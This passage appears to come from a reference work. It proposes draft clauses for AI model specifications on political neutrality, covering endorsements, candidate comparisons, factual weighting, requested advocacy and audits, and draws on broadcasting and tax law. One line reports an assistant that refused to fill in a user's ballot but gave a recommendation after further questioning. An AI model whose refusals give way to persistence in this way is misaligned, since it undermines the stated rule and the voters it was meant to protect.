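A specification drafted from these rules would bar an assistant from endorsing candidates but let it write a campaign speech for anyone who asks. It would also require the developer to publish how the assistant chooses which candidates and topics to compare, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic does in its specification. It would have to draw on more than one legal regime, because each was designed for a different kind of speaker.

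| Regime | Whom does it bind? | What speech? | What test? | Over what unit? | What remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-time rule | US broadcasters | Candidates' own appearances | Equal opportunities for rivals | One use of the station | Comparable airtime |
| Fairness doctrine (to 1987) | US broadcasters | Controversial public issues | Reasonable opportunity for opposing views | A station's overall programming on the issue | Airing the missing side |
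| Due impartiality | UK broadcasters | News, political controversy, current policy | Balance suited to the subject and programme | A programme or linked series | Breach rulings and fines |
| German fee test | Public broadcasters | Everything they offer | No gross failure of diversity and balance | At least two years of output | The fee becomes unconstitutional |
| Campaign ban | US charities | Support for or opposition to candidates | Facts and circumstances | One activity, or several together | Warning or loss of tax exemption |
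| Hatch Act | US federal employees | Activity aimed at a party's or candidate's success | Purpose, time and place | One act | Reprimand to dismissal |
| Civil Service Code | UK officials | Advice and other official work | Equal service to any government | The official's conduct | Internal complaint, then the Civil Service Commission |
| Education Act | Schools in England | Teaching on political issues | No partisan promotion; fair treatment | The material and how the teacher presents it | Court action |
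| Federal AI purchasing | Companies selling AI to agencies | Answers from the models they sell | Accuracy, and no hidden ideology | The model | Suspension or termination |

A developer can combine these rules, for example by taking the test for voter guides from tax law and the unit for audits from Germany. The remedies are harder to borrow, because only the two older US broadcasting rules put the missing side in front of roughly the same audience.

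### Five draft clauses

The five clauses below are this reference's illustration, and no developer has adopted them. Others have proposed parts of the idea. Fisher and colleagues argue that neutrality can be desirable in AI for the same practical reasons as in the media, universities and government. Wilde and colleagues turned journalists' editorial standards into a benchmark. Nobody appears to have published a version based on the tax rules for charities, although those rules deal most directly with comparing candidates.

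#### Clause 1: endorsements

> The assistant does not support or oppose a candidate or party in its own voice, even if a user asks for its opinion. If a user wants help choosing, it compares every candidate's positions with the user's stated priorities and explains its reasoning.

This clause comes from the ban on campaign intervention, with some of the reticence that the Hatch Act requires. A charity can obey the ban by saying nothing, but voters ask an assistant questions directly, so the clause has to give the assistant something useful to do instead.

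The clause bars the assistant from giving its opinion even when a user asks, because an assistant talks to so many people. A friend who names a favourite candidate influences a few people. Suppose an assistant advises 200,000 voters in one state to back the same candidate, and 1% of them switch from the rival. Those 2,000 switched votes change the margin by 4,000. OpenAI has a related reason for not letting its models decide what is good for society. If they did, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

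Critics could fairly call the second sentence of the clause an indirect endorsement. If a user cares about rent and buses, and the assistant reports that Lee is the closest match, the user will probably take that as advice to vote for Lee. The assistant has also decided which of Lee's positions count and how much, and the Dutch test showed how badly chatbots can do this.

Unlike an endorsement, a match rests on priorities that the user can see and change. A developer could allow matching only for elections where the assistant has passed a test with invented voters, and have it list the candidates' positions in all others. A complete ban on matching would be easy to get around. Claude, for example, refused to fill in Mia Taylor's ballot but gave her a recommendation after a few more questions.

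#### Clause 2: comparisons

> The assistant compares everyone on the official ballot, or everyone who meets a criterion the developer published before the campaign. It covers a published list of topics for that office and any topic the user names. It tells the user when it can't find a candidate's position.

The clause takes its rule on which candidates to include from the equal-time rule and the US rules for candidate debates, and its rule on topics from the IRS's voter-guide rulings. It relies on criteria set in advance because rival candidates can hear a broadcast but can't hear what an assistant tells a voter.

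In a race for governor, the list of issues might contain taxes, schools, health care, crime, housing and energy. In a crowded race, the threshold for including a candidate might be 3% in an average of polls. People can debate both the list and the threshold before anyone knows whom they will help.

A list written in spring can miss what becomes the election's main issue. Suppose a dam fails in October, and Novak had cut the budget for inspecting it. An assistant that kept to the six topics would protect Novak. The developer should be able to add a topic during the campaign, as long as it records the date and reason and applies the topic to every candidate in the race. This brings back some of the discretion that Justice Stevens disliked in the Forbes case, but Novak's campaign could at least see the change and object.

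#### Clause 3: weight

> On questions that evidence can answer, the assistant weighs views by the evidence and explains how strong that evidence is. On questions of value, it presents the main positions the public holds. If a question involves both evidence and values, the assistant answers each part separately.

Ofcom's decisions on climate programmes and the Dimmock judgment both support this clause. It also fixes a problem in OpenAI's 2025 rules, which required the model to divide its attention according to both acceptance and evidence. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a LessWrong discussion of an earlier edition, complains that popular opinion seemed to determine both attention and truth, and proposes that models be made to separate empirical claims from value judgements. Askell and colleagues take a similar position in Claude's constitution, where they ask for multiple perspectives when "empirical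 or moral consensus" is lacking.

Ofcom can take months to decide whether a film's subject was settled, but an assistant has only seconds and may face a question nobody anticipated. Naming acceptable sources in advance would help. Wilde and colleagues sort sources into six types, such as primary, scholarly and journalistic, and separately flag outlets under state control. Experts applied the six types consistently, with an agreement of 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but a source of a good type can still be wrong.

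The trouble with this clause is that people also disagree about where facts end and values begin. If asked whether it is racist to require voters to show ID, one person will cite turnout figures and another will say the figures miss the point. Whoever decides whether the question is about facts or values therefore has some influence over the answer.

A rough test is whether two people who accepted all the same evidence could still disagree. They could hardly disagree about how many people voted, but they could disagree about whether voter ID laws are racist, because they may mean different things by the word. The assistant should therefore report the turnout research as fact and the rest as a dispute. The test doesn't help when people reject each other's evidence, but it stops a party from turning a fact into a matter of opinion just by denying it. The clause would also need OpenAI's exception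 for slavery and genocide, since public opinion has sometimes favored both.

#### Clause 4: requested advocacy

> If a user asks for one-sided political writing, the assistant writes it, with the same quality of help for every side. The opinion is the user's, but the assistant keeps to the facts and tells the user if a claim they want to include is false.

The first sentence follows the IRS's example of a museum that rents its hall to any candidate at the usual price. The last comes from the methodology test for educational groups. Unlike the museum, which provides only an empty room, the assistant provides the words, so it is less obvious whose speech they are.

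There are good reasons to treat persuasive writing that a user asks for as the user's own. The user picks the position, can rewrite the text, and decides whether anyone else sees it. People attribute a speech to the senator who gives it, even if someone else drafted it. Similarly, under Claude's constitution, persuasive writing that a user has asked for doesn't count as lying. Fisher and colleagues also cite the Kalven Committee, which argued in 1967 that the University of Chicago should stay neutral so that its professors and students could argue freely. An assistant that never endorses anyone can likewise help its users argue.

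A user who knows little about rent control may accept whatever arguments the assistant offers, in which case the assistant has chosen nearly everything except the conclusion. The draft therefore treats the opinion as the user's but holds the developer responsible for any facts the assistant adds. Similarly, a newspaper editor decides which letters to print, but the opinions are still the letter writers'. A developer might prefer to disclaim responsibility for both the opinion and the facts, but that would be awkward for a company that also claims First Amendment protection for its model's answers.

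Equal help can also widen an existing gap between campaigns. If Novak has 50 staff using the assistant and Lee has two, Novak will get far more out of it. The same is true of printers and halls, but the IRS looks at the terms on which a charity offers them, not at who benefits most. Equal help can also narrow the gap, since a candidate who can't afford a speechwriter may gain more than one who has three. A developer can still limit mass-produced messages, as OpenAI does, as long as the limit is the same for every campaign, and the clause isn't meant to replace OpenAI's ban on targeted manipulation.

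#### Clause 5: audits and complaints

> The developer audits large samples of political answers from each major model, topic by topic, and publishes the results. Anyone may complain about an answer. An outside panel rules on patterns of unequal treatment, and the developer publishes each ruling and what changed as a result.

This combines the German judges' demand for systematic evidence with the American Bar Association committee's idea of acting on patterns. Most of an assistant's answers are private, unlike a broadcaster's programmes, and next month's model may answer differently.

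The auditor needs large samples. Suppose an assistant refuses 5% of requests from one side and 3% from the other. With 100 requests per side, the standard error of the difference is √(0.05 × 0.95/100 + 0.03 × 0.97/100), or about 2.8 percentage points, which is larger than the two-point gap. The auditor needs about 1,700 requests per side for the gap to reach three standard errors.

Wilde and colleagues offer a workable model for the panel. They have specialists with deliberately varied outlooks judge each answer independently, and a more senior expert settles disagreements. They also replace about 500 of their prompts every month to keep up with the news.

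Campaigns would try to abuse a complaints procedure, as the anti-nuclear coalition did under the fairness doctrine. The panel could discourage this by asking anyone who complains of unequal treatment to submit a matching pair of requests to the assistant. It would run each request 100 times and dismiss the complaint if the answers showed no consistent difference. The audit should also count unjustified refusals, so that an assistant can't get a better result by avoiding politics.

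None of this would reach people who have already read a slanted answer. But a developer, unlike a broadcaster, often knows which accounts received it. If an assistant gave users false information about Lee's record in October, the developer could send them a correction before they voted. To find them, it would have to search private conversations, and some users would object to that more than to the original mistake.

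### Openly partisan products

The first three clauses are defaults that an operator could switch off. A conservative magazine or a socialist party could build a chatbot that argues its side, on two conditions.

The first requirement is that the chatbot tell users, at the start and again if they ask, that it follows political instructions. Ofcom requires much the same of "personal view" programmes. OpenAI's policy on this is unclear. Maginative reported that the February 2025 edition of the Model Spec barred operators from presenting an assistant as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda, but the October 2025 edition approves an answer opposing affirmative action that includes no such notice.

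The second condition is that the operator can choose the chatbot's positions but not the facts. The magazine's chatbot could argue against every climate policy, but it couldn't deny that the world has warmed or give the wrong date for an election. The developer would also have to offer all sides the same model on the same terms. Some operators would move to a less demanding developer, which is a real drawback but probably less harmful than letting a hidden instruction mislead users about the facts.

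### Users in different countries

Abortion divides the main American parties far more than those in much of western Europe. An assistant that used American positions everywhere would see partisan disputes in some countries where they don't exist and miss disputes that do. Claude's constitution acknowledges that what is appropriate on political subjects "may vary across regions and cultures", but it doesn't specify whose opinions should count.

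The draft would have the assistant present the positions held in the country the question is about. A German who asks about abortion law in Texas should hear the positions Texans hold. If the question isn't about a particular country, as in "Should abortion be legal?", the assistant can use the user's own country or mention that the debate differs between countries. Only the value positions should change between countries. The evidence on whether a policy works doesn't depend on where the user lives, although the policy may work differently there.

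This approach doesn't work where people can't speak freely. Polls in a dictatorship are a poor guide to what the public thinks, and the official ballot leaves out anyone the government has banned. Under clause 2, the assistant should name prominent candidates whom the authorities excluded and give the stated reason. In OpenAI's example for historical questions, a model asked about Tiananmen Square should describe the 1989 massacre and add that China censors discussion of it.

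Local law can also prohibit something the draft allows. For example, the Brazilian electoral court's rules would probably require the assistant to turn matching off. The assistant should tell Brazilian users that a legal rule is the reason, or they may assume it has nothing to offer.

### What should an assistant do with a remembered political view?

An assistant with memory can easily give each user the answer they would like. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which people preferred models that reinforced their views, so developers have a commercial reason to allow this.

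OpenAI's October 2026 edition now restricts this, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). The model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. An inferred preference can never override an explicit instruction of the same or higher authority. If a user asks how the model used their personal context, it should answer fully and accurately. Mowshowitz quotes a passage, also relevant to voting advice, under which the model shouldn't treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

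These rules cover most of the problem. A user who asks for a speech supporting Novak may be a volunteer, a student or a journalist, so the assistant shouldn't later treat them as a Novak supporter. It can remember that a user is a nurse in Ohio and mention how a health bill affects nurses there, but it shouldn't make a stronger case for the bill because it thinks nurses like the bill.

The draft adds a test in which an auditor sends the same political question with and without a remembered profile and checks whether each position gets the same weight in both answers. Fisher and colleagues call this consistency uniform neutrality. The auditor should also compare which profiles get reminders to vote.

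What a model remembers about a user can also leak into what it writes for other people. KIberblick describes an OpenAI example in which a user once told the model that she was pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. The model should treat her political views with the same care. If she asks for a message about the office Christmas party, nobody should be able to guess from it how she votes.

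### Six requests

The regimes often require different responses to the same real request, partly because they were written for different speakers. The table applies each one to an assistant by analogy.

| Request | One regime | Another regime | The draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Who should I vote for?" | Campaign ban: a charity can't name anyone | Fairness doctrine: a station could endorse in an editorial | No endorsement, but matching on request |
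| "How do Lee and Novak compare on abortion?" | Campaign ban: a single-issue guide can be campaigning | Due impartiality: a programme may cover a single issue | A comparison on abortion only |
| "Write a campaign speech for Novak." | Civil Service Code: an official can't write it at work | Equal-time rule: a station can't censor a candidate's speech | The speech, and one for Lee on request |
| "Was the 2020 US election stolen?" | Campaign ban: contradicting a candidate near an election is risky | UK due accuracy: a news programme must get it right | No, with the evidence |
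| "Do humans cause climate change?" | Fairness doctrine: a station might have had to air sceptics | Due impartiality: no need for a denier | Yes, with the evidence |
| "Why are Democrats letting illegals invade our country?" | Fairness doctrine: a programme could stick to a narrow subject | Due impartiality: a major matter needs a wide range of views | An answer about border policy, with both parties' accounts |

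The assistant could reply to the voter: "I don't recommend candidates. If you tell me what matters most to you, I can show you how each of them compares." Some users will insist on a pick. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 edition, a user demands that the model pick a side in a debate, and the model flips an imaginary coin. That is a nice way to get out of an argument, but it is a bad way to answer a voter, who might act on the result. If the voter says they always vote for their party's nominee, the assistant can tell them who that is.

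The abortion comparison can cover only that issue because the user chose it. "Pro-life" and "pro-choice" are each side's name for itself, so describing what each candidate would do is safer: "Lee would keep abortion legal until about 24 weeks. Novak would ban it after six weeks, except when the mother's life is in danger." If Novak has voted on three bills and Lee has only filled in a newspaper questionnaire, the assistant should say so, because votes are better evidence. It should also mention that other candidates are on the ballot.

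Suppose the person asking for Novak's speech wants to include the line "Lee voted to close our hospital", but Lee voted to keep it open. The equal-time rule would require a station to broadcast the line if Novak said it on air. The draft treats the assistant differently because the assistant is writing the speech, not just carrying it. The assistant leaves the line out, explains why, and perhaps suggests a vote of Lee's that Novak can truthfully attack. The user can still put the line back as their own claim.

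In October 2024, a charity would have had to be careful about discussing the 2020 election. Donald Trump was running again and said that the election had been stolen, so a charity that publicly contradicted him would have met several of the IRS's factors for campaign intervention. An assistant must be accurate no matter who is running. It should say that Joe Biden won, that courts rejected dozens of lawsuits, and that recounts and audits in contested states confirmed the result. It can add that investigators found some individual cases of fraud, though far too few to change the outcome.

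Millions of Americans would dislike that answer. An assistant that aimed only for equal approval might say something vaguer, which is why clause 3 settles the facts first. The assistant can still answer without insulting anyone. OpenAI's 2025 edition lets a model explain that a theory has no factual support, but rules out "blanket condemnation" and attempts to persuade the user. If the user asks whether states were right to expand postal voting that year, the assistant should give both sides, because that separate question is partly about values. If a user asks how the election was stolen, rather than whether it was, the assistant should correct the premise in the same way.

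The climate question is the easiest of the six. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has called human influence on warming unequivocal, so the assistant can answer "yes" and give a sentence or two of evidence. The case is harder if the user then asks for an op-ed arguing that humans have nothing to do with warming. Clause 4 requires the assistant to help every side equally, but also to keep to the facts. The assistant could instead write a strong piece about the cost of climate policy or the uncertainty in long-range forecasts. For a student who has to defend outright denial in a debate, it could list the arguments that deniers use and mark the false ones. OpenAI's rule about presenting any point on an opinion spectrum might allow more, depending on whether denial counts as an opinion.

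The immigration question is a real one, but Democrats would reject some of its wording. A good answer would first state that the Border Patrol recorded more than two million encounters at the southwest border in fiscal year 2022. It would then give the Republican explanation, that President Biden relaxed enforcement, and the Democratic one, that people were fleeing violence and poverty and that Congress had failed to fix the asylum system. One sentence can note that Democrats dispute that they were "letting" it happen. If the assistant instead corrected each word, the user would reasonably feel lectured, though adopting the user's wording would be worse.

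A tester should compare this with the answer to "Why do Republicans love putting children in cages?" The second answer should also start with what happened, including the separation of thousands of children from their parents in 2018. The assistant fails if it objects to only one of the words "cages" and "invade."

### What is new here?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's current specifications already contain much of the draft. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to volunteer political opinions, both companies allow advocacy on request, and OpenAI's rules on memory are about as strict as the draft's. The draft mainly adds the published criteria for comparing candidates, the separate standards for facts and values, the notice about an operator's political instructions, and the outside panel.

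Anthropic might object that fixed criteria don't suit a model trained to use judgment. Yuval Shany observes in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that many parts of the constitution offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, though it also contains concrete tools for interpreting Claude's decisions. But the constitution also describes cases where firm rules are worth their drawbacks, such as when the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. Elections are a good example, because every campaign gains by pushing a vague standard in its own direction. Anthropic could put clause 2 in the more specific guidelines it gives Claude alongside the constitution.

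Unlike the other clauses, Clause 5 is a promise by the company, because a model can't audit itself or appoint a panel. OpenAI's Model Spec already includes public commitments about how the company trains and deploys its models, so a promise like this would fit there.
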